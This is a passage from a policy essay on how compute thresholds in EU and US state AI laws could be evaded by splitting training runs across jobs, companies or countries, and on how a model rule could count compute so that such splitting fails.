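Pistillo and Villalobos also suggest lowering the threshold in proportion to the compute that a technique saves. They estimate that distillation and similar forms of reuse cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so the American threshold would fall to 10^25 for these models. It would then cover the student in the example, at 2 × 10^25.

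The estimate of a tenfold saving combines studies that measured different things. TinyBERT, a small language model, had about a seventh as many parameters as its teacher. Orca used about a tenth of the compute of ChatGPT, one of its teachers. In a reinforcement learning study, a student with teachers matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth as many steps. But a student a tenth of its teacher's size may be less capable, so size alone doesn't show a tenfold saving.

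A drafter needs to know how much compute an equally good model would have needed without a teacher. In the most direct comparison for language models that Pistillo and Villalobos present, the best students needed 60 per cent less compute, a saving by a factor of 2.5. Using that factor would lower the threshold only to 4 × 10^25, which is too high to cover the student in the example, whereas a factor of 10 would cover it.

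Reported compute savings from model expansion range from 20 to 76 per cent. The suggested threshold for expanded models is 5 × 10^25 operations, or 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings. If a developer trains a small model with 10^25 operations, expands it and trains the result with another 5 × 10^25, the total is 6 × 10^25, which is below the ordinary threshold of 10^26 but above both adjusted thresholds.

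These savings also vary widely. The 76 per cent comes from an image-recognition model, and the same method saved only 39 per cent on BERT-Base, a small language model. Both are far smaller than the models that compute laws are meant to cover, so the savings may not hold at that scale.

Even with accurate figures, lowering the threshold for expansion alone could be unfair. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that equally capable models should be treated equally, however their developers built them. Better data and better algorithms also save compute, but no one proposes a separate threshold for each of those. A lower threshold only for expansion might therefore cover one model and exempt an equally capable one whose developer had found better data. Regular reviews of the general threshold could account for all these savings together.

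An early draft of SB 1047 would instead have covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have accounted for every kind of compute saving, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it.

Merging raises a simpler problem of double counting. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and makes two copies. It trains one further on computer code and the other on science, with 2.5 × 10^25 operations each, and then merges them. Adding the two models' totals gives 1.7 × 10^26 but counts the base model twice. Counting it once gives 1.1 × 10^26. If the law counted only the larger of the two totals, which are equal here, the result would be 8.5 × 10^25, and splitting the later training between the two copies would keep the merged model below 10^26.

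Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once and adding the separate training of each copy. But for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, they would count only the compute of the largest one. Ten models of 10^25 operations each would then count as 10^25 instead of 10^26. They argue that such a combination mostly uses abilities its parts already have, but acknowledge that developers could use the exception to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines have no exception like this for combined parameters. A law designed to resist splitting would be safer without one, at least until there is better evidence about what these combinations can do.

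### Compute spent when the model is used

Developers can also improve a model's answers without further training, by letting it reason for longer before it replies or having it produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for each answer can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. The possible savings are larger for mathematics and programming.

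One proposal would also count the extra compute used when a model is run with more than its normal amount. Suppose a model took 10^24 operations to train and normally uses about 10^11 per output. If its developer ran it with 10^14 per output instead, the law would treat it like a model trained with 10^26 operations.

Such a rule would be hard to apply because the developer often doesn't decide how much compute each answer uses. A customer may choose a longer reasoning time months after release, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it for as long as they like. One of the main advantages of a compute threshold is that the developer can report a reliable total before training, and this rule would make that impossible. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that hundreds of models are large enough to benefit from extra compute when answering, too many for a regulator to monitor easily.

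They suggest that cost may limit the problem, since a service that spends a thousand times as much on every answer would be expensive to run. That is a good reason to expect few such commercial services, but it is less reassuring about someone who needs only one answer, such as a method for making a weapon.

Epoch AI adds that a model's abilities depend on the tools it can use. OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with tools, though its training compute was the same. Capability tests can measure this if testers give the model the tools and reasoning time that a determined user would have. A training threshold can still determine which models to test, but it will miss small models that become dangerous only when run with a great deal of compute.

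When a developer uses a model's answers as private training data for another model, the EU already counts the compute used to generate those answers. So a developer can't avoid the EU's threshold by moving work from training into data generation, unless it also publishes the data.

### Would small developers be covered?

The main objection to counting earlier models is that anyone who adapts a large open model would inherit its whole compute total. Suppose a university group downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^21 more. At the price Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, the group's own training would cost about $700. But its model's total would exceed 10^26 operations, and a law that simply counted the total would give the group the same duties as a company that had spent $140 million.

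The choice of which compute to count could affect many people. By the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

The EU answers the objection by treating the question of which compute counts separately from the question of who has the duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $9 million at the same 2024 price. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most people who fine-tune a model will therefore not have provider duties.

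The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed to train a model on a given amount of new data rises with the model's size. But for a small original model, trained with 10^23 operations, a third of the compute would cost only about $23,000, which a start-up could afford. The start-up's duties would, however, be limited to documenting the modification, summarizing the new training data and having a copyright policy for it. The heavier duties apply if the original model posed systemic risk.

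If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. For the 2 × 10^26 model in the example, the limit would be twenty times higher, about 6.7 × 10^25, if the modifier knew the original compute. Developers of open models can therefore spare their users some uncertainty by publishing the models' training compute.

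The one-third test leaves a gap near the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. But the added training is only 31 per cent of the original, so the second company normally wouldn't become a provider. If the first company had done all the training itself, all of it would have counted. The Commission describes the one-third test as indicative, so it could treat such a case differently, but a law would still need to specify which company was responsible.

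American laws protect small developers mainly through revenue tests. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that their 15 per cent rule would also protect small developers, because fine-tuning a model at the American threshold on that scale would cost more than $15 million.

All these protections exempt modifications that use little compute, and some of those are dangerous. If the university group's $700 of fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards, the group would still have no duties under the one-third test or the 15 per cent rule. The Commission's guidelines say that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above one third will change the risks, which seems to imply that the provider should plan for smaller ones. A company that offers fine-tuning only through its own service can at least watch what customers do, but the developer of an open model can't watch what people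 do with it once they have downloaded it.

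## Whose compute should be added together when several companies take part?

Suppose a parent company plans to train a model using 1.2 × 10^26 operations and divides the work among three subsidiaries. Each carries out 4 × 10^25 operations and passes the saved model to the next. The finished model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26, but no subsidiary has used that much compute. Whether the law covers anyone depends on how it defines a developer.

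### How the laws define a developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. On a literal reading, none of the three subsidiaries meets the compute condition, so a model could qualify as a frontier model under the bill without anyone qualifying as its frontier developer.

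SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person who controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. But the definitions use the term only in the $500 million revenue test for large developers. If the group in the example earned $900 million, any of its subsidiaries would pass that test. None would have the duties of a large developer, though, because each would first have to qualify as a frontier developer on its own compute.

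A regulator could apply the words "initiated the training" to the parent, because they could describe whoever ordered a run as well as whoever operated the chips. The parent planned all 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the regulator could argue that it intended to use that much compute through its subsidiaries. A court might agree, or it might hold that each subsidiary used only its own compute. The phrase is less useful against the first subsidiary, which started the training but intended to use only 4 × 10^25 operations itself.

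New York's RAISE Act copies the wording on developers and affiliates in California's SB 53. But the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) also defines "person", which SB 53's definitions do not. The term includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Three subsidiaries carrying out one plan would probably count as a single person that used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and so would three unrelated companies with a shared plan. The regulator would have to prove that they acted together, but not that they had the same owner.

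Illinois has the same broad definition of a person. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier version, the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers anyone who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model "using computing power" above the threshold. It leaves out California's separate condition that the developer itself used the compute, so it could include the first subsidiary. The subsidiary's lawyers could still argue that "using" refers to its own share.

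Under the EU's AI Act, the provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark. The threshold applies to the model's total compute, however many companies contributed. Each subsidiary's share in this example exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its own, but three shares of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would also exceed it because they are added together.

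| Law | Whose compute counts | Use of affiliates | The three subsidiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer's own | Revenue only | Unclear, unless the parent counts as having used all the compute |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer's own, but a group acting in concert can be one developer | Revenue only | Probably covered as a group |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed bill) | Probably everything used to train the model | Revenue only | Probably covered |
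| EU AI Act | Everything used to train the model | Not needed | The company that markets the model is covered |

California would need a new statute to resolve the doubt. Legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the legislature each year from 2027.

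### Joint ventures, contractors and volunteers

In a joint venture, one company may do the training while its parents have the revenue. Suppose two unrelated developers, each with $2 billion in revenue, set up an equally owned company to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The venture is a frontier developer under all three state laws, and it can report on the model because it holds the records. But it has no revenue of its own. If control means owning more than half, neither parent controls the venture, so neither parent's revenue counts and the venture has only the lighter duties.

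The UK's carbon market rules deal with shared businesses by counting any operation for which a group is responsible even "in part". New York might reach a similar result by treating the venture and its owners as one group acting in concert, with revenue of $4 billion. That reading is untested, and a court could equally decide that the owners are only investors.

When one company trains a model for another, both may be developers. Suppose a bank hires a specialist firm to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The specialist trains the model, and the bank initiates the training and arguably uses the compute by paying for it. Counting both as developers would help a regulator, because the specialist knows how many operations it ran and the bank knows what it will do with the model next.

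According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the RAISE Act excludes companies that only use, deploy, license or host other developers' models. On this reading, the Act exempts a cloud provider that rents out chips and a customer that licenses a finished model, but probably not the bank, which had the model made.

If the bank instead hired two specialists to train the model one after the other, using 7.5 × 10^25 operations each, neither would pass 10^26, and the first might not know about the second. Only the bank could report the total. The first specialist wouldn't have to publish anything when it handed over the half-trained model, because SB 53 doesn't treat sharing a model mainly for further development as deployment. Contract engineers might notice the arrangement, but legislators removed contractors from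 the bill's whistleblower protections, according to the committee's analysis.

Open collaborations divide the work among many more people. The volunteer-style runs so far, such as Covenant-72B, have been far below the thresholds. If a future run reached 1.2 × 10^26 operations with 10,000 equal contributors, each would have supplied 1.2 × 10^22, worth about $8,400 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. New York's definition could make all of them one "group", but requiring a safety report from someone who lent a few graphics cards would be pointless.

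The coordinator is a better choice. It picks the model's design, starts the run and combines the updates, so it has the records and fits the words "initiated the training". Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider is usually the coordinator of a consortium, but sometimes the consortium itself. In California, a regulator would still have to show that the coordinator "used" the volunteers' compute. A project without a coordinator would be even harder to regulate, and the regulator might have to look for whoever published the finished model.

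### A way out through revenue

The heavier duties in the state laws apply only to a developer that passes both the compute test and the revenue test. An established developer with $3 billion in sales could therefore avoid these duties without splitting the run, by having a new company with no customers do all its training.

Small frontier developers still have basic reporting duties. But National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation as applying to large frontier developers. The main penalty section of the Illinois bill also names only large developers. A small developer that ignored its reporting duties might therefore face no fine under these provisions.

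Counting affiliates' revenue blocks the simplest version of this route. If the established developer owns the new company, their revenues are added together, and the new company counts as large from its first day. But the new company still counts as small if its founders and a few friendly investors own it and none of them has control.

The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue. Suppose an independent start-up with no sales in 2026 releases a frontier model in March 2027 and earns $2 billion by December. It becomes a large developer only in January 2028, after selling the model for ten months. California's legislators accepted some risk of this kind. During the bill's passage, they raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and they acknowledged in one of SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may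 then need further legislation.

New York's original RAISE Act used a spending test. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered developers that spent more than $5 million on the compute for a single model and more than $100 million in total. A new company that had spent $150 million on training and sold nothing would have counted as large under that test, but not under the amended law. But companies can divide spending too. Three subsidiaries that spent $40 million each would all be below $100 million unless the law added their spending together.

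California's vetoed SB 1047 applied its cost test to the model. The same committee's *SB 1047* describes a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million at average market prices. A developer couldn't have avoided the test by founding a new company, because the market price of the compute is the same whoever pays. The drawback is that a fixed sum buys more compute every year. At the 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If that price halved in two years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26, and any model trained with fewer operations would be exempt.

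### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that a law should identify large developers without first deciding which models are large. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The paper also suggests variants, such as counting only spending on compute.

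Under this approach, splitting a training run doesn't help a company stay under the threshold. If a company spends $1.2 billion on three jobs, the full $1.2 billion counts, whether the jobs trained one model or three. The regulator doesn't need to trace saved models from job to job, or decide whether to count compute twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier save, or how to treat a model whose design was discovered by another AI model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but expect different states to choose different ones.

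They also argue that some dangers come from the firm as a whole. A thief might steal a powerful training method, an employee might sabotage the company's security, or dozens of small models might together do what none could do alone. A test of each model's compute could miss these dangers. A covered company would instead report regularly on dangerous abilities in anything it was training, storing or deploying, and nobody would have to define what counts as a "new" model.

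A developer could try to evade the law by spreading its research budget over several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that American law already has tools for this. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners ("piercing the veil"), or merge related companies in a bankruptcy. Labour law can treat several companies as one employer, and banking law has tests for common control. They add that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so a bad-faith attempt at evasion would be particularly obvious.

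The small number of firms is the more convincing part of this answer, because courts often refuse to treat separate companies as one. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, a taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court wouldn't hold him personally liable on the complaint as drafted, though it left open the possibility of treating the ten companies as one business. In *Owens Corning* (2005), which they cite on bankruptcy, a federal appeals court rejected a proposal to combine the debts and assets of Owens Corning and its subsidiaries. Both doctrines also usually apply only after someone has lost money, whereas an AI regulator needs to know who is responsible before training begins. Banking law is a better model because it defines control in advance.

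A spending test can also miss newcomers. A start-up that spends $200 million a year could afford a training run of 10^26 operations and still be far below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to firms well behind the frontier. They say they do not have a very good answer for regulating those firms, but would still want special rules for the leading developers, whose models may pose new kinds of risk.

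Another objection is that the test can burden a whole firm because of one model, or even when none of its models is near the frontier. A company that spent $1.1 billion on forty modest general-purpose models, for example, would meet the test. How much this matters depends on the duties imposed. A yearly statement about all its models would cost such a company little, but a licence for each would be expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between light and heavy duties, though their sample definition excludes spending on narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims.

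*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the usual case for a test based on the model, which is that compute tracks capability and is fairly easy to measure. Such a test can also apply from the first day of training, even to a newcomer with no revenue. Spending is harder to measure because a company has to decide which salaries and buildings count as AI research. A company that designs its own chips may also pay much less for the same computation than one that rents them.

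The two approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law that would cover any developer with at least one model above 10^26 operations or $100 million in compute costs, and then regulate how the whole company manages risk. They call this a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already goes partway, since it requires a large developer's published framework to address internal governance and the security of unreleased models. But when a model's compute brings the company under the law, the regulator still has to decide whose compute to add together.

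### What counts as control?

The state laws define an affiliate by control but don't specify how large a shareholding amounts to control. Suppose company P owns 40 per cent of company Q, and thousands of small investors own the rest. P supplies all of Q's chips, can veto its training plans and has an exclusive licence to sell its models. The table compares how four possible tests would treat P and the joint venture with two equal owners.

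| Test of control | Does P control Q? | Who controls the joint venture? | Main evidence | Cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | No | Neither owner | Share register | Low |
| At least 25 per cent of voting shares | Yes, if its shares carry votes | Both owners | Share register, voting agreements | Low to moderate |
| Control by contract | Probably | Depends on their agreement | Contracts, board minutes | High |
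| Benefit from the result | Yes | Probably both | Licences, revenue shares, accounts | High |

Majority ownership is the easiest test to apply, but a company can avoid it by keeping its stake at 50 per cent. American banking law sets the level at 25 per cent of any class of voting shares. The Federal Reserve can also find control below that level if one company has a controlling influence over another, but it must give notice and hold a hearing first. A firm can therefore usually tell whether it controls another, and the regulator can use the slower procedure for cases such as a 24 per cent shareholder with a veto.

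A contract test would identify P's power over Q most accurately, but P and Q hold the documents it relies on. The benefit test would catch someone who finances a nominally independent laboratory to use its models, but also ordinary customers and passive investors who have no say in training. American accounting rules reduce that problem by requiring both power and benefit. In some cases where ownership doesn't settle the matter, a company must include another in its accounts if it directs the other's most important activities and takes a significant share of the gains or losses.

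New York will collect some evidence on ownership. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large frontier developer to list everyone who holds a stake of 5 per cent or more, or held one in the previous five years, if the company or its ultimate parent is privately held. For publicly traded companies the minimum is 50 per cent, so P's 40 per cent stake in Q wouldn't have to be listed if Q were publicly traded. The developer must also renew the statement when the model changes hands, which would help a regulator follow it from one company to another.

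However, only large frontier developers file these statements, so a group that has kept each of its companies below the compute threshold, or kept their revenues separate, may have nothing to file. The statements are more useful for checking known developers than for discovering that three small ones have the same owner.

### Companies in different countries

A developer can't avoid the state laws just by moving abroad. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. According to IRMI's summary, the RAISE Act applies to frontier models built, deployed or operated even partly in New York.

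Collecting the evidence is harder. If the three subsidiaries were in three countries, each government would see a company that had used 4 × 10^25 operations, and none would have much reason to investigate. A regulator that did suspect a common plan might find that a foreign company register doesn't name the real owner, or that a foreign court won't enforce its demand for training records.

The company that sells the finished model is the easiest for a regulator to reach, because it wants customers in the regulator's country. The EU generally requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who must keep documents available for the authorities. Since the EU counts all the compute used for the model, the provider has to account for jobs that its partners ran elsewhere. But a regulator loses this leverage if the companies never sell the model in its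 country. They could train a model in three countries and use it privately in a fourth, for example to speed up their own AI research.

Tax authorities have dealt with a similar problem by making one company report for its whole group. Since 2016, many countries have required multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million to file a single report on their income and taxes in each country. The parent company normally files it with its own tax authority, which shares it with other participating governments. A parent could report the total compute used to train each model in the same way. This would work only if the parent's government took part, and that government might be reluctant to share details of its leading developers' models. Unrelated companies that train a model together have no common parent, so their governments would have to agree which company should file.

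## What would a compute threshold that resists splitting look like?

Most parts of a rule that resists splitting already appear in laws or published proposals, but no law has all of them. The model rule below is a synthesis that no legislature has considered in this form, and its numbers are illustrative. It requires a short registration at 10^25 operations, the EU's level, and imposes the full duties at 10^26, the American level.

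1. *Model.* The thresholds apply to each model separately. A model's total includes the training of any earlier model whose parameters went into it.
2. *Addition.* The total includes every operation that trained the model, in any job, at any site and in any year. It also includes the operations the developer used to generate training data for the model. Each operation counts once.
3. *Developer.* Compute counts no matter who supplied it. The duties fall on whoever directs the training or has it done to order. Affiliates, and companies that follow a common plan, count as one developer. Someone who independently adapts a released model has no duties unless the adaptation itself uses more than 10^25 operations.
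4. *Small jobs.* A developer may leave out jobs of less than 10^22 operations until the jobs it has left out for one model add up to 10^24. It must then count them all.
5. *Tiers.* A developer registers any model that will use more than 10^25 operations. The full duties, such as testing and risk reports, apply above 10^26. Planned compute counts as well as compute already used.
6. *Avoidance.* The regulator may disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes was to keep a model or a developer below a threshold.
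7. *Records.* For any model above 10^24 operations, the developer records which saved model each job started from and which it produced. It gives a running total to anyone who takes the model over. If a developer can't produce these records, the regulator may presume that all its jobs of more than 10^24 operations within 18 months trained one model.
8. *Exit.* Six months after the full duties begin, a developer may apply for release from them by showing that the model is harmless. The release ends if the developer trains the model further.

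| Clause | Splitting it answers | Evidence needed | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Successive jobs, or a new name for each stage | The saved model each job started from | Knowing the model's history |
| Addition | Several sites, providers or years | Usage figures from every site | Keeping a running total |
| Developer | Subsidiaries, partners and contractors | Share registers, contracts, signs of a common plan | Collecting figures from other companies |
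| Small jobs | Thousands of tiny jobs | A rough tally | Less work than counting every job |
| Tiers | A few pieces just below the main threshold | The training plan | One short form |
| Avoidance | Arrangements the drafter didn't foresee | Internal documents, timing | Legal advice in doubtful cases |
| Records | Hidden links between jobs or owners | The records themselves | Storage and occasional audits |
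| Exit | More training after a model has won its release | Test results, later training records | Falls only on developers that apply |

### Where the clauses come from

Counting compute by model comes from the EU's AI Act. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that under the Commission's guidelines, a developer can't escape this count by calling the last stage of training a new model, even if someone else does that training on the provider's behalf. The Commission takes a similar approach to finished AI systems in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* says these treat connected systems as a single system if together they materially influence an individual decision, so dividing the design doesn't avoid the rules.

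Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, not later training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training alone, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, and that nobody can remeasure a model each time someone adjusts it. The 1 per cent figure is out of date. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of the compute for its reasoning model, R1, on later training. Counting only pre-training would also make splitting easy. A developer could stop a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 9 × 10^25 and call the remaining quarter fine-tuning. The model rule limits remeasurement by placing no duties on most people who adapt a model.

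The rule is stricter than the European Commission's guidelines on synthetic data, which leave out publicly accessible data. A developer knows which data it generated itself, so it can count the compute used to generate that data whether or not it publishes it. The rule doesn't require the developer to work out which model wrote the text it found on the web.

The developer clause takes the idea of companies acting in concert from New York's law. An affiliate would be a company that holds at least 25 per cent of another's voting shares, as in American banking law. A cloud provider that only rents out chips isn't a developer. For people who adapt a model, the clause sets the threshold at a fixed amount of compute, whereas the EU sets it at a third of the compute used to train the original model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's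 Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the EU test is hard to apply when the original figure is unknown.

California's vetoed SB 1047 also used a fixed amount. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recounts that the bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The model rule's limit of 10^25 operations is lower, so an outsider can add at most a tenth of the main threshold before taking on duties.

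The small-jobs clause corrects a weakness in the EU's 3 MW exclusion for boilers, which counts any number of small units as zero. Suppose a developer divides a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations into 12,500 jobs of 9.6 × 10^21 each. A plain exclusion would count none of them. The model rule counts every job, including the first 104, once the 105th takes the excluded compute past 10^24 operations. A developer can therefore leave out at most 1 per cent of the main threshold.

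Record-keeping could be a burden if the law required too much detail. Erben and colleagues note that hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, so a log for each chip would be unwieldy. They would accept records of the average number of chips, how heavily the developer used them and the total running time, so a restart after a failure would not need its own entry. The model rule adds only a record of the chain of saved models, which developers must track anyway to resume training.

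The 18-month limit in the records clause comes from Seferis and Fist, who assume that developers want to finish a new model within that time. The limit applies only to the presumption, so a job from three years ago still counts if it trained the model. If usage figures are missing, the regulator could estimate them. The AI Act's criteria for designating models, reproduced in *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (2024), allow the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training to replace a count of operations.

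The avoidance clause resembles the one in the EU's carbon border regulation and has the same weakness, because the regulator must prove that avoidance was the purpose. It is therefore only a backstop. Ordinarily, the regulator would count the parts of a split run together and impose fines only for concealment and false statements.

### How the lower tier changes the incentive

Suppose the full duties cost a developer $5 million, as in the earlier example of a $200 million project. With one threshold at 10^26 operations, the developer has to pay the whole sum as soon as it crosses that line. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would impose the same $5 million jump on a developer planning 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and many more developers are near the lower line.

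Adding a lower tier reduces the jump in cost at 10^26 only by the cost of the duties moved to that tier. If registration and records cost $100,000, crossing 10^26 still costs another $4.9 million. The law can reduce this jump by using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and making the most expensive duties depend on test results. In the table, those duties are the safeguards, which cost $4 million, while testing and reporting cost $0.9 million.

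| Design (costs in $ million) | Added at 10^25 | Added at 10^26 | Added if tests find danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 10^26 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| One threshold at 10^25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Registration, then full duties | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Registration, then tests, then safeguards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4 |

In the earlier example, splitting added $4 million to the developer's costs. Under the last design, a developer that expects its model to pass the tests would save only $0.9 million by staying below 10^26, so splitting would lose it money. But a developer that expects a bad result would save $4.9 million by avoiding the tests, so it would still gain from splitting. The tiers are therefore less effective at discouraging splitting among the developers that most concern regulators.

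Registration helps with the others in a different way. If the only threshold is 10^26, a developer needs just two pieces to make a run of 1.2 × 10^26 look exempt. To keep every piece out of the register as well, it needs at least twelve. If it does register a piece, it has to state on the form which saved model the training started from, and a false statement is easier to prove than an intention to avoid the law.

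The form could fit on a page and would list the developer's owners, the planned and completed compute, the location of the chips, and any models that supplied parameters or training data. Erben and colleagues find that developers have reliable estimates once they commit chips to a run, between a few days and two weeks before training starts. They suggest a short notice around then, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. They suggest that developers who update a model continuously give notice when they decide to follow a training plan expected to pass the threshold within a set time. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission.

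Splitting matters more when the threshold triggers heavier duties. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system for advanced models based on aircraft certification. A developer would need permission before training any model above a large compute threshold, and again before releasing it. If the developer could split its run to stay below the threshold, it would avoid the entire process. The proposal therefore lists better tracking of compute among its three urgent recommendations. Much simpler rules on splitting could be enough for a law that only required a yearly report.

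### Six test cases

In each of these cases, the counted total is the figure that the rule compares with its thresholds.

| Case | Compute used | Counted total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive jobs at two providers | 8 × 10^25 at one, then 4 × 10^25 at the other | 1.2 × 10^26 | Full duties |
| Parallel training at two sites | 6 × 10^25 at each | 1.2 × 10^26 | Full duties |
| Three subsidiaries | 4 × 10^25 each | 1.2 × 10^26 | Full duties for the parent |
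| Start-up adapting an open model | 2 × 10^24, added to 2 × 10^26 | 2.02 × 10^26 | No duties |
| Distilled model | 2 × 10^25 for training and 8 × 10^23 for data | 2.08 × 10^25 | Registration |
| Forty university projects | 3 × 10^23 each | 3 × 10^23 each | No duties |

If a developer splits a training run between two cloud providers, neither provider's records show a total above 10^26, but the developer knows that the second job continued the first. It has to add them together and comply from the start, because planned compute counts. If it stays silent, the regulator needs to find both jobs, which probably requires the providers to share data. The regulator can then count the jobs together without proving the connection, unless the developer's records show that they trained different models.

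The rule treats parallel training the same way whether the sites exchange updates every second or once a day. It doesn't need to define a cluster or set a minimum connection speed, so low-communication training doesn't weaken the rule as written, although such training does make an undeclared run harder to find.

The three subsidiaries each used 4 × 10^25 operations, but they trained one model and their parent directed the work. The parent files one set of reports. California's wording leaves it unclear whether anyone in this group is a frontier developer. If the three companies were unrelated but followed a common plan, they would count as one developer and have to agree which of them files.

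The start-up's own training would have cost about $1.4 million at 2024 prices. Its model's total training compute is above 10^26 operations, but nearly all of that came from the original developer, which still has duties for the model it released. The start-up would also be exempt under the EU's one-third test and SB 1047's fine-tuning limit.

For the distilled student model in the earlier example, the rule counts the compute used to generate its training text with the teacher model, but not the compute used to train the teacher. The developer therefore only registers the student, but lists the teacher on the form. A regulator that knows the teacher is powerful can choose to look more closely at the student.

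The rule correctly excludes the university projects. Research groups at twenty universities use the same training code, but each project starts from scratch and produces its own model. Together the projects use 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which would be enough to require registration, but the rule counts each model separately, and each is below even the record-keeping threshold. Sharing code isn't a reason to combine their totals, because code doesn't carry over anything an earlier model learned. If one project continued training another's saved model, the rule would count those two together, at 6 × 10^23 operations.

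### Cases the rule decides badly

Registration may not be enough for the distilled model if it is nearly as capable as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos would cover every model distilled from a covered model. That would include this one, but also the many small models that large developers distil for phones and other simple uses.

A chain of independent companies can also take a model past 10^26 operations without any of them having the full duties. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and four others in turn add 4 × 10^24 each. The total reaches 1.06 × 10^26, but no single adaptation exceeds 10^25. The companies would count as one developer if they had a common plan, but otherwise the regulator can at most designate the final model. Like every compute threshold, the rule also doesn't cover someone who removes a model's safeguards with $700 of fine-tuning.

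Other results are too harsh. A developer that lacks enough electricity at one site may have to spread its training over eight, which wastes compute. In the earlier example, this raised the compute needed for the same model from 8 × 10^25 operations to 1.2 × 10^26. The developer would then have the full duties, though the same model trained at a single site would have needed only registration. It could apply to be released from those duties after six months, but it would already have paid for the tests.

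The limit for adapters also creates a notch. If the start-up increased its training from 9 × 10^24 operations to 1.1 × 10^25, it would go from having no duties to having all of them, because the original model's compute would then count toward its total. A law could soften this by letting the start-up rely on the original developer's tests and report only on what it had changed. The EU already limits most adapters' duties to their own modifications.

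### Who should be able to change the level?

The numbers in the rule will go out of date faster than its structure. Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold as technology changes. The Commission can do so by a delegated act, a regulation it makes under powers granted by the legislature. Article 97 of the *EU AI Act* gives it this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects.

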